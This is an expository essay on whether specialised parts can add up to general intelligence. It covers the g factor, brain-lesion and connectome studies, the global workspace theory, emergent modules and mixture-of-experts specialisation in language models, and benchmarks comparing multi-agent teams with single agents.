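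Pietraszewski and Wertz argue that Fodor was working at the intentional level. He described modules as cut off from what the person knows, which assumes that everything the person knows comes together in one central place. At the functional level there is no such place, because the person consists entirely of mechanisms and none of them has access to everything. Evolutionary psychologists work at that level, and by modularity they mean only that the mind has many mechanisms with different functions. Pietraszewski and Wertz consider this an obvious consequence of natural selection.

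The two sides of the debate over modularity often talk past each other, but encapsulation doesn't require a central agent. An engineer can list which databases each program in a composite system can read. A program that can read only its own database is encapsulated from the rest, even if no program can read all of them.

Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, replies that many people on both sides use "module" to mean a mechanism that is domain-specific, or restricted to a narrow kind of information. The theory of natural selection can't settle whether every mechanism in the mind is like that without further evidence, because selection could also have produced some mechanisms with a broad range.

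Egeland's sense of the word is also the one that matters for composite systems. The argument that narrow components can produce general intelligence because the mind is modular works only if the mind's modules are narrow, and a module can be functionally specialised without being narrow. Barrett and Kurzban count a rule of logic as domain-specific because it accepts only statements of the form "if P, then Q", although P and Q can be about anything. By the same reasoning, a large language model would be domain-specific because it accepts only text broken into numbered pieces. A mind made of modules that broad could be general regardless of how they were joined.

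Someone who argues the opposite, that people are general because they have a part that no collection of narrow programs has, can't rely on encapsulation either. Fodor's argument shows that thinking draws on information from many places, but narrow programs can do that too if they share a database. They need evidence that at least one mechanism in the mind works across many subjects.

Egeland suggests that each side make predictions that could turn out wrong. For example, if people used independent modules for words, numbers and shapes, skill with words would not predict skill with numbers.

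## What makes the brain's specialised parts work as one general intelligence?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common, such as tests of words and numbers. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g*, a paper on attention and test scores, calls this one of the best-established findings in psychology. It counts against a mind of fully independent modules, but it doesn't explain why the scores are correlated. The cause might be a general part that every task uses, good connections between specialised parts, or overlap among the many parts that different tasks use.

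### Four explanations of g

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman described positive correlations between people's results on different mental tests. The general factor, or g, summarises these correlations statistically. According to *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* (Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues, 2026), g typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in people's test results, and a person's rank on it depends very little on which set of tests they took.

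Psychologists still disagree about what causes the correlations.

| Explanation | Why scores on different tests correlate | Does every test use the same part? |
|---|---|---|
| Single factor (Spearman) | One mental resource contributes to every test | Yes |
| Sampling (Godfrey Thomson) | Tests happen to draw on many of the same small elements | No |
| Mutualism (Han van der Maas) | Abilities help one another grow | No |
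| Process overlap (Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway) | Most tests need some of the same few processes, such as controlling attention | No, but some parts have a very wide range |

Spearman thought the single resource might be a kind of mental energy, and later researchers suggested mental speed. Thomson, a British psychologist, replied that a general factor could appear without any general resource.

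Suppose the mind has 1,000 small elements that matter equally and vary independently from person to person. One test draws on 500 of them at random, and a person's score is the sum of those 500. A second test draws on its own random 500. On average, 250 elements will be in both tests, so the expected correlation between the scores is:

r = shared elements / elements per test = 250 / 500 = 0.5

Ten such tests would produce a strong general factor. It would account for 55% of the variation ((1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10), more than it does in real tests. If each test drew on only a third of the elements, the general factor would account for 40%.

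The chance that all ten tests use a particular element is 1 in 1,024, so only about one element in the whole mind would contribute to every test. With 20 tests, there would almost certainly be no such element, but the general factor would be just as strong.

Van der Maas and his colleagues proposed mutualism in 2006, the theory that cognitive abilities help each other develop. A child who reads well can learn more from a mathematics textbook, and being good at mathematics can help her follow more of what she reads. Suppose people's capacities for words and for numbers are unrelated, and a person's final skill in each equals her capacity for it plus a quarter of her final skill in the other. If the two capacities vary equally across people, the final skills will have a correlation of 2 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25²), or about 0.47.

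Process overlap theory revises Thomson's idea. As *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains it, a test question usually needs several mental processes, some specialised and some general, but no single process is needed for every question on every test. The general processes are needed more often than the specialised ones. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* adds that a strength in one specialised process can make up for a weakness in another within the same subject area, but nothing makes up for a weak general process. Someone who keeps losing track of long instructions will do badly on both verbal and spatial puzzles, even with a large vocabulary.

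On this theory g is only an index, as Schmank, Goring and colleagues (2019) put it in *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*. It summarises many abilities without being one of them, just as a price index summarises the prices of many goods.

Since all four explanations predict positive correlations, g alone can't show that the mind has a general part. It can't rule one out either, because it describes only differences between people. If everyone had exactly the same general reasoning mechanism, that mechanism might be what makes them all generally intelligent, but it would produce no correlation because it wouldn't make anyone score higher than anyone else.

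Brain damage provides better evidence, because it removes some parts and leaves others. If Thomson's elements are spread evenly through the brain, losing a given amount of tissue should harm reasoning about equally wherever the damage occurs. If the brain has a general part, the location of the damage should matter a great deal.

### Reasoning without language

Language is an obvious candidate for the general part, since people can talk about anything, and Carruthers proposed that it joins the outputs of separate modules. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* that it doesn't do this in adults. They describe a language network, a connected set of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes that responds to the meanings of words and the structure of sentences. It responds in the same way to speech, writing and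 sign language, and is active when people understand or produce language.

The most direct evidence comes from people with severe aphasia, who have lost much of their ability to use or understand language after brain damage. Some of them can still solve mathematical and logical problems, make plans, work out what caused an event, and understand what another person believes. Other people speak normally after brain damage but have trouble reasoning. Language is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for these kinds of thought.

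Brain scans of healthy people support the same conclusion. The language network is largely inactive while people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about someone else's thoughts. Other areas do these tasks, some of them very close to the language network.

Fedorenko and colleagues also consider whether children need language to learn to reason. Some deaf children spend years with almost no language because their parents don't sign. This harms many aspects of their thinking and delays some kinds of reasoning, but they can still learn mathematics and gain detailed knowledge of the world.

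Other researchers have found that people with aphasia do reason worse. *Inner Speech*, a review of research on silent self-talk, describes a study of 107 people with left-hemisphere strokes. Those with aphasia did worse on Raven's matrices, a test in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern, especially when the puzzle depended on relations between shapes. But a stroke often damages several neighbouring areas at once, so patients can lose both language and reasoning even if neither depends on the other. One person who reasons well without language is therefore stronger evidence about whether reasoning depends on language than a low group average is.

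That argument works only if the person has really lost their language. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* objects that most of the well-known cases are people who have lost grammar but can still match words to pictures and may be able to talk to themselves silently. People with more basic damage to language, who can't do even that, did badly on the paper's reasoning tasks.

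*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes two people with extensive damage to the language network. Neither could name a single picture aloud, and one could write the names of only 2 out of 60. It concludes that people don't need the network to understand events in pictures, although the network is active when healthy people do the same task. But both patients could still match words to pictures, so their cases don't answer the objection.

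In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Watumull argues instead that language creates thoughts. He bases this on aesthetics and linguistic theory, and doesn't explain how the patients can still reason. On the evidence so far, the language network is unlikely to be the brain's general reasoner, though silent speech may help with some problems.

### The multiple-demand network

The neuroscientist John Duncan has proposed a better candidate, the multiple-demand network. This is a set of areas, mainly in the frontal and parietal lobes, that become more active during many kinds of difficult task, such as remembering locations, switching between rules or solving an unfamiliar puzzle. *Task and stimulus coding in the multiple-demand network* describes a map of the network drawn from scans of 449 people. The network's core has ten regions in each hemisphere, which are far apart but strongly connected.

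*A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* suggests that such a network lets the brain select, change and assemble the simpler steps that make up complicated behaviour, as the situation requires. Any system capable of complicated behaviour needs some way to do this, and an orchestrator does much the same job in a composite system.

The network responds to many kinds of task, but Fedorenko and colleagues report that it doesn't respond to ordinary language or to reasoning about other people, which relies on a separate network. If this network is the brain's general part, it is less general than the whole person, who can do both.

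Different mental tasks use much of the same brain tissue. *Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences* reports scans of 60 young adults doing 12 tasks from an intelligence test. The average overlap between the areas active in any two tasks was 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical areas. Two random halves of the brain would overlap by 0.5 on average. Some of the extra overlap probably came from looking at a screen and responding, which have little to do with intelligence. A scan also can't show whether a task needs an area that is active during it.

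In 2018, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, tested the network's importance in 80 people with brain damage. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems when past learning is of little help. The study had three steps:

1. The researchers mapped the multiple-demand network in 63 healthy people and the language network in 220. The maps gave the probability that each point in the brain belonged to each network.
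2. They added up those probabilities across each patient's damaged area to estimate how much of each network the patient had lost.
3. They estimated each patient's fluid intelligence before the injury from age and a word-reading test, then compared it with the patient's present scores on two sets of puzzles.

Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network had lost more fluid intelligence (r = −0.30), while damage to the language network made no detectable difference (r = 0.04). Patients also took a test in which they listed as many words as they could beginning with a given letter. After the researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence, damage to the language network predicted lower scores on this test (r = −0.28) and damage to the multiple-demand network did not. Together, these results rule out the simple explanation that larger injuries make people worse at everything.

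The effect is modest, since a correlation of −0.30 means damage to the network accounted for about 9% of the variation in how much fluid intelligence the patients had lost. Woolgar and colleagues left out people with obvious aphasia, so the study provides little evidence about the most severe damage to language. They also didn't test damage to white matter, the fibres that connect distant areas.

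A larger study did not confirm the result. In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) gave 12 of Raven's puzzles to 227 patients and 165 healthy people.

| Group | Average score out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Healthy people | 8.67 |
| Damage outside the frontal lobes | 8.07 |
| Damage to the left frontal lobe | 7.71 |
| Damage to the right frontal lobe | 6.49 |

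Only the two groups with frontal damage did significantly worse than healthy people. Among the 176 patients with usable scans, those with damage to the multiple-demand network did no worse than the rest, and the extent of that damage didn't predict their scores.

This is weaker evidence against Duncan's theory than it seems. Only 23 of the 176 patients had no damage to the network, which makes for a poor comparison group. Cipolotti and colleagues also measured the extent of damage as the percentage of the injury that fell inside the network, whereas Woolgar and colleagues estimated how much of the network was lost. Suppose one patient has an injury of 2 cubic centimetres, all inside the network, and another has an injury of 50 cubic centimetres, with 20 inside. The first patient's extent is 100% and the second's is 40%, although the second has lost ten times as much of the network. When Cipolotti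 and colleagues analysed the network's regions separately, damage to one region in the right frontal lobe did predict lower scores.

Members of the same team (Mole, Ruffle and colleagues, 2025) then tested 247 patients on analogies and deductions as well as Raven's puzzles, in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*. An analogy question might ask whether 5, 6, 7 or 6, 5, 7 is more like 1, 2, 3. A deduction question might say that Sarah is smarter than both Diane and Heather, and ask whether Diane is smarter than Heather. All three tests depended on a similar network in the right frontal lobe, which suggests machinery that works across several kinds of problem. Patients with right frontal damage did worse on the analogies than those with left frontal damage, but on the deductions they did worse only when the question had no definite answer, like the one about Diane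 and Heather. Mole and colleagues think the frontal lobes contain several separable processes, some of them on the left.

The most recent study, *Cognition disconnected*, points to a different place again. Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026) calculated g for 473 patients from 23 tests. Lower g was associated with damage where the left temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, and with damage to white matter in the left hemisphere. The choice of tests may explain much of the disagreement between studies. Raven's puzzles contain no words, while the 23 tests included naming objects, repeating sentences and remembering lists of words, which usually depend on the left hemisphere.

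When Sozer and colleagues removed the variation due to g, which is what the tests have in common, their brain maps for language, memory, speed and spatial ability became more distinct from one another. Accounting for g makes the brain's specialised parts easier to find.

The studies disagree about which areas matter most, but location matters in all of them, so Thomson's elements can't be equal and evenly spread. There isn't good evidence for a single general part either. Process overlap theory fits the results better than Spearman's or Thomson's original theory, because a few areas affect many kinds of reasoning and different tests depend on different areas.

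Fluid intelligence also leaves out some of what people need in everyday life. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, including Duncan, 2022) reports that loss of fluid intelligence explains why patients do badly on several standard tests of planning and control, but not why they do badly on a more lifelike task.

### Connections across the whole brain

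Sozer and colleagues found lower g in patients whose injuries had probably cut the connections between the left frontal and temporal lobes, and between the temporal and parietal lobes. They inferred the cuts from maps of healthy brains and did not observe them in each patient. If the inference is right, a person can lose general ability when the parts survive but are disconnected.

Buchanan and colleagues looked for the same relationship in 38,824 adults, most of them without brain disease. They divided each brain into 85 regions and measured 818 connections between them. People with stronger connections tended to have higher g, and this pattern appeared in every lobe. For 72 of the 85 regions, g was related to the number of fibre paths the scans detected nearby.

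Each relationship was small. For the whole network, people who were one standard deviation higher on measures of the number of paths were on average about 0.18 standard deviations higher in g. People with larger brains also tend to have more detectable paths and slightly higher g. When the researchers corrected for the size of each region, the average regional relationship fell from 0.10 to 0.03. They argue that this correction may remove a real effect, because larger brains could help partly by having room for more wiring.

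Two recent studies have conflicting results on whether the overall layout of the brain's network matters. *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (2026) tested a theory that g comes from coordination across the whole brain. In 831 young adults, higher g was associated with weak, long-range connections and with a "small-world" layout, in which most connections are local but a few long ones keep any two regions only a few steps apart.

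Petrova (2026), in *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study*, reports the opposite result from a team at the University of Michigan. The team studied brain scans taken at rest from 5,937 children and 847 adults. None of nine measures of the whole network, including efficiency and small-worldness, usefully predicted general ability. Measures of how individual regions connected to their neighbours did predict it, with 36% to 39% of the predictive power of a model that used all of the more than 87,000 connections.

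Both studies used adults from the same research project, so differences between the participants probably don't explain the conflicting results. The first study combined data on physical wiring and patterns of activity, while the second used activity alone. The Michigan result is a good reason to distrust claims that a more intelligent brain is simply a more efficient network. The useful regions were spread across the brain, so the result doesn't suggest that intelligence has a single location.

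*Decoding the human brain during intelligence testing* measured brain activity while people solved problems on a test, rather than while they rested. In people with higher intelligence, four frontal and parietal regions were connected to a wider variety of the brain's modules. A region's total connectedness was unrelated to intelligence.

Such findings make it harder to choose between a general part and good connections as the explanation for general intelligence. A region that receives information from many specialised areas and helps coordinate them has a wide range because of its connections. Fodor's central systems needed similar access to everything a person knows. Such a coordinating region would be of little use if the areas it connected had nothing to contribute.

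### The global workspace

Bernard Baars's global workspace theory explains how specialised processes could share information without a general reasoner in charge. *Insights into conscious cognitive information processing* describes many specialised processes working unconsciously and in parallel, with a small shared memory that holds information for a few seconds. Only the most significant information enters this memory, where it becomes available to processes throughout the brain. The theory holds that this availability makes the information conscious.

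Suppose someone smells smoke while reading. The smell enters the workspace and displaces the book. Memory might then supply the fact that there is bread in the toaster, hearing might detect that the smoke alarm is silent, and movement systems might prepare the body to stand up. Every process receives the smell, so nothing has to select in advance the ones that can use it, which avoids part of the router's problem.

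But the brain still has to select what is significant enough to share, and that can take as much knowledge as routing does. For example, a faint hesitation in a friend's voice may matter more than the loud music behind it. *Insights into conscious cognitive information processing* also objects that such a small, brief memory is poorly suited to complex problems, which may require people to keep a lot of information available while they work.

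Researchers have tested the theory mainly as an account of consciousness. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) brought together supporters of two rival theories, who agreed in advance which results would count against each. The global neuronal workspace theory, a version of the theory that specifies the brain areas involved, predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image disappeared. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, which reviews the results from 256 participants, the burst didn't occur. The equipment should have been able to detect it, since the same areas had responded strongly when the image appeared.

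The rival theory's main prediction also failed, and supporters of the workspace theory dispute how to interpret the data. The participants were looking at images, not solving unfamiliar problems. To test whether a workspace contributes to general intelligence, researchers would need a task that requires people to combine information from several specialised systems. They would also need a way to disrupt the sharing of information between those systems while leaving each one intact.

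## Does the comparison with the brain carry over to AI systems?

Several researchers compare composite AI systems with the brain. The brain has specialised parts and people are generally intelligent, so perhaps an AI system with specialised parts could be too. Burnell and colleagues use a modest version of this argument. They mention that the brain has modules whose functions are "different (but interconnected)" and give this as one reason to test an AI system as a whole, but they draw no conclusion from it about how to build one.

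Goldfeder and colleagues call the brain "a system of systems" and infer that no single system will be able to adapt as people do. They don't expect a system of systems to be general, since they deny that human intelligence is general. *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* (2025) contrasts the brain's many mechanisms with the single mechanism of a language model, and concludes that "true autonomy requires a modular architecture".

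The single example of the brain is enough to show that a system with specialised parts can be general, but not that a system with enough specialised parts will be. None of these researchers states that stronger conclusion outright, but anyone who expects the imaginary assistant to become general after its thousandth program is assuming it.

Brain injuries are evidence against the strong conclusion. If Sozer and colleagues are right that disconnecting regions lowers general ability, two people can have the same working parts but different general ability. The brain is also only one example, so it can't show that a general system must be modular. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, point out that nearly everyone has two brain hemispheres, yet some people who lose one to surgery early in life develop close-to-normal abilities.

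Even the weak conclusion doesn't quite cover a system whose parts are all narrow, because some of the brain's parts, such as the multiple-demand network, may have a very wide range. Single neurons are certainly narrow, but if they count as the parts, then one large neural network also consists of narrow parts, and the comparison no longer applies specifically to composite systems.

### Five differences

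The comparison would be more useful if composite systems also had whatever makes the brain's parts work well together. Nobody has a complete list of the features responsible, but five seem likely to matter. The table covers four, and the fifth is having a body with needs.

| Kind of system | Parts learn together | Parts share internal representations | Information flows both ways | Parts share a memory |
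|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | No | No | Only between router and program | Not by default |
| Pipeline | Usually not | No | No | Not by default |
| Orchestrator | Usually not | No | Yes, through the orchestrator | The orchestrator's notes |
| Team of agents | Usually not | No | Yes, in messages | Often, as shared files |
| One model with tools | Only the model learns | No | Yes, in calls and replies | The model's text so far |
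| Mixture of experts | Yes | Yes | Not within a single pass | Yes |

A child's sight, hearing and movement develop at the same time, so each can adjust to the others. But an engineer building a switchboard can finish the chess program before the router exists. The advantage of separate training is that improving one program can't damage another. When a single network learns several subjects, changes that help with one can disturb what it has learned about the others. But separate training also prevents transfer, in which learning one subject improves performance on another.

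Shared representations let one part use another's unfinished work. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, describe how this happens in a transformer, the design behind most language models. Each piece of text has a running list of numbers, known as the residual stream, and every component reads the list and adds to it:

new list = old list + attention's contribution + experts' contribution

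A late component can therefore use what earlier ones worked out without a translation into words. Stockfish, by contrast, might return only a move and a score of +0.8, so an orchestrator that has to explain the move to a beginner receives none of the reasons for it. Workers that are copies of one language model have all learned the same concepts, but they still exchange text.

The brain also sends information in both directions. For example, a later word can change what people hear when a cough hides an earlier sound. In a pipeline that transcribes speech and then translates it, the translation model can't have the audio transcribed again, but an orchestrator can.

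A mixture of experts is surprisingly unlike the brain in how its parts exchange information. Within a single pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a late expert's output can affect an early expert only after the network has produced some text and taken it back as input. A team of agents is more like the brain in this respect, although the messages between agents carry much less information than the links inside a network.

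A shared memory is the easiest feature to add, since an engineer can connect every program to the same database. But each program also has to be able to use the stored information. Stockfish can't use a note that the user is new to chess unless something converts it into a lower skill setting, so very narrow programs that share a memory still need a capable orchestrator.

The last difference is that a person's specialised systems all serve one body. Hunger, pain and tiredness help settle which task comes first. Most composites instead get their priorities from a designer or user. A driverless car is more like a person in this respect, because its parts control one vehicle and a low battery limits them all. This difference matters less under definitions of general intelligence that cover only non-physical tasks, because they don't require a body.

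However, the body's limited energy might explain why the brain is modular. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and activating only a few neurons for each task saves some of it. If saving energy were the only reason for specialisation, the brain's modules might have little to do with intelligence. Researchers can test this with artificial networks, because their training doesn't penalise them for using more neurons.

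### Modules that nobody designed

Han and colleagues looked for modules in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. None of the models had built-in divisions between subjects. The researchers used 46 tasks in four areas that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

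They wrote pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, they multiplied the change in its activity between the two questions by how strongly the model's answer depended on that neuron. They then compared the most important 0.1% of neurons for each task. Tasks in the same area shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and tasks in different areas shared 3.0%.

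To check that the neurons mattered, the researchers replaced their activity with the values from the other question in the pair. This usually harmed performance on tasks in the same area much more than on tasks in other areas.

| Neurons disabled | Drop in accuracy, same area (points) | Drop in accuracy, other areas (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
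| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The models made grammatical mistakes after losing language neurons but mostly reasoned as before. When they lost physical-reasoning neurons instead, they still wrote well-formed sentences, but their conclusions were wrong.

These modules are far from isolated. The overlap between different areas is 3.0%, while two random sets that each contained 0.1% of the neurons would share about 0.1% of their members or less. The match with the brain is also partly an assumption, because many of the 46 tasks have no brain scans of people doing them.

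Still, the result shows that a network can develop specialised parts without a need to save energy. Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation arises because it reduces interference between tasks. Predicting the next word of a detective novel can require logic, an understanding of motives and a sense of whether a bullet could have come through the window. Separate groups of neurons let a model use these abilities at the same time, and learn more about one subject without overwriting what it has learned about another.

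That supports the idea that modularity and broad ability go together, but it doesn't show that finished narrow programs can be combined into a general system, because the modules in these models came from broad training on one objective. GPT-2, an older model that couldn't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. This fits the explanation that learning the tasks created the finer divisions, but doesn't prove it, because GPT-2 is also much smaller.

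### What the experts are expert in

Engineers create the divisions in a mixture of experts. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025) says that this design "mirrors human cognition", because the brain also has specialised regions that work together. But most experts don't handle just one subject or one kind of thinking, so the likeness is not close.

Herbst and colleagues gave a language model 20 passages in which a particular expert had been highly active and asked it to describe the expert's job in a sentence. Another model could usually use the description to pick out new passages that activated the same expert. Many of the jobs were very narrow. One expert dealt with chemical and biological word endings such as "-amine", and another closed brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. A third completed rules from role-playing games, for example by expanding "DR" to "Damage Reduction". A few came closer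 to covering a subject, including one that was active mostly in patents and legal documents.

Other experts seem to be used for all kinds of input. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted exam questions into nine subject areas and found that the same two to five experts in a layer received up to 70.5% of the router's total weight, whatever the subject. These experts, which the researchers call a "standing committee", responded to words such as "which", "suppose" and "the".

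The method may partly explain that result. By default, the researchers recorded the router's choices at the last piece of text in each question, and multiple-choice questions often end the same way. This could make routing look less dependent on the subject than it is.

Wang and colleagues also switched off the committee in one layer at a time. Correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer, and the share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to more than a third. Random guessing would score about 25% on four-option questions, so the model had probably lost the ability to give a usable answer, not just some knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare this with switching off other experts, which might have done similar damage.

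In the most detailed study, *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked inside the experts and picked out the most important 6.25% of neurons for chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while those from different domains shared 15% to 24%. Chance would give about 6%.

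The neurons for each domain were spread unevenly over many experts, which also held neurons for other domains. For a typical domain, between 13% and 23% of the experts held most of the neurons that were important to that domain alone, and the router tended to choose those experts for that kind of text. This explains how some researchers could find experts that specialised in particular subjects while others found no clear boundaries.

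The format of a task mattered as well as its subject. When the same kind of content appeared once as multiple-choice questions and once as text to generate, the two sets of important neurons overlapped by only 35%. The networks were thus partly organised around answering multiple-choice questions, which few people would consider a separate mental faculty.

These models have specialised parts, but those parts don't correspond to the experts. Copying the brain's general plan, with many sub-networks and a router, doesn't reproduce its division of labour.

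### Building in the brain's divisions

An engineer can impose that division of labour. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, took small language models and made four copies of every layer. The copies became experts in language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, each corresponding to a network in the human brain. Training had three stages:

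1. Another AI model labelled each sentence in 3,055 worked examples with the expert it suited, and each expert trained on its own sentences.
2. The researchers froze the experts and trained the router on the same examples.
3. They trained everything together on 939,000 general examples.

The experts kept their specialities through the third stage, even though it was by far the longest. The researchers compared the results with an ordinary model trained on the same data and with a version whose experts had received random sentences in the first stage.

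| Version | Average score, OLMo-2-1B | Average score, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No experts | 37.7 | 35.8 |
| Experts given random sentences | 37.6 | 33.6 |
| Brain-like experts | 38.7 | 36.3 |

Brain-like experts improved scores by only 0.5 to 1 point over having no experts. A 2026 version of the paper, also called *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, extends the work to a model with 3 billion parameters and claims more cautiously that the design outperforms or matches comparable models. It also reports that the brain-like models behave more like people in a set of classic psychology experiments.

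Removing the logic expert greatly reduced mathematics scores, while removing the social expert raised them slightly. Removing the language expert usually brought every score down to the level of guessing. By contrast, some people with severe aphasia can still reason. The likely reason for the difference is that the model receives every question as text and its early layers send nearly everything to the language expert, whereas a person with aphasia can look at a picture puzzle instead.

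The experiment shows that brain-like divisions are compatible with broad ability, at least in small models. It doesn't show that the divisions create that ability, because all four experts began as copies of a model that already had some ability in every area. To test that claim, researchers would have to start with parts that had never learned anything outside their own speciality.

### A general factor across AI models

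Researchers can calculate a general factor like *g* from the test scores of AI models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed 19 models with published results on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores, whereas Krakauer gives a typical range of 40% to 60% for people. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found 66% in a study of 591 models.

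Much of this could be because newer models are better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend with release date, the factor still accounted for 77%. The factor also seems to have weakened as developers began to specialise, from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those released in the next six months. Each of those groups had only seven models, and the data stop at the end of 2025.

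After subtracting the general factor, Krakauer also found that most of the remaining correlations were negative. He takes this as evidence that models gain in one skill by losing in another. But the calculation would produce negative correlations even without such trade-offs. The five benchmarks had almost equal weight in the general factor, so each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero after the subtraction, and a positive remainder on one benchmark requires negative ones elsewhere. If five remainders vary equally and add up to zero, their average correlation must be −1/4. Krakauer's was −0.24.

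The general factor itself is real, but it describes differences between models and says little about whether any one of them is unified. Suppose 19 companies each sell a switchboard of five unrelated programs, one for each benchmark, and richer companies buy better programs of every kind. If a company's budget accounts for three quarters of the variation in each program's score, any two scores will have a correlation of 0.75. The general factor will then account for

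(1 + 4 × 0.75) / 5 = 80%

of the variation, slightly more than Krakauer found after removing the trend. Yet no program in any of these systems would contribute to more than one benchmark. And, as with people, identical models would show no general factor, however well integrated they were.

Correlations between real models' scores could also come from their overlapping training data and from developers' work to improve results on the same well-known benchmarks. Krakauer therefore separates the statistical pattern from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it, as psychologists do with *g*.

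To learn whether a system is unified, researchers have to change something in it and see what else changes, as Han and colleagues did by disabling neurons. Researchers could do the same with a composite by training it in one subject and testing it in others. If they gave a switchboard's algebra program more training, the switchboard's physics scores would stay the same unless the router had begun sending physics questions to that program.

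## What can composite AI systems do that their parts cannot?

A composite system can outscore each of its parts without gaining a new ability. If one program solves the first 20 of 30 puzzles and another solves the last 20, the two together solve all 30, but each puzzle was already solvable by one program or the other. To show that combining parts creates an ability, researchers need a task that the whole completes and every part fails, which total scores rarely reveal.

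Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe AlexNot, a puzzle solver without neural networks that scores 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. They joined it to NVARC, the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, and the pair scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the previous year's winning score as 24.03%. If the two programs' successes are unrelated, and the pair gets credit whenever either has the right answer, its expected score is:

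1 − (1 − 0.1333) × (1 − 0.2403) = 34.2%

The real pair scored slightly lower than that. The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so the comparison is rough, but the pair's whole gain could have come from puzzles that at least one of the programs could solve alone.

### Teams and single agents on the same budget

Teams of agents usually do more work than single agents, and the extra work alone can improve results. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a team of Claude Sonnet 4 agents led by the larger Claude Opus 4 beat Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal test of research tasks. It also reported that such teams use about 15 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat. The gain could come from teamwork, the extra tokens, or both.

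Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate the two. They gave single agents and teams the same tools, the same instructions and the same maximum number of steps, which team members had to share. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of work, using four kinds of team:

- Independent: the agents work alone, and a last step joins their outputs without comparing them.
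- Centralised: an orchestrator directs the agents and checks their results.
- Decentralised: the agents all exchange messages and try to agree.
- Hybrid: the team has an orchestrator, and the agents can also send one another some messages.

The table gives the change in average score relative to a single agent.

| Work | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on websites | +9% | −35% |
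| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing faults in software | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, the average score rose from 34.9% with one agent to 63.1% with a centralised team. A single agent searched the news, then company filings, then other sources, and ran out of steps before it had looked deeply into any of them. A team could search several sources at once.

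The Minecraft tasks don't divide like that. An agent working alone made a diorite wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, although looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages about the task.

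Teams look better on tests that ask for a single answer, because the agents can vote. If five agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority of them will be right 84% of the time. Real votes help less than this because copies of the same model often make the same mistakes. Voting can't help at all if each agent does a different step of a job. Errors then go unchecked and build up, as they do over a router's hand-offs.

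Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent scored above about 45%. The office tasks were an exception, since a single agent scored 62.9% and a decentralised team still did a little better. They tested models from 2025. If the tendency holds, teams should help the much stronger models of late 2026 on fewer of these tasks.

Some of the study's numbers need care. Its error amplification figures, 17.2 times for independent teams and 4.4 times for centralised teams, are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced. The teams' failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of single agents. The budgets were equal only as upper limits. By the researchers' own measure of overhead, the teams ranged from 58% to 515% above a single agent. Each model attempted only 20 of the software tasks and 20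 of the command-line tasks, so one task changed its score on that set by five percentage points.

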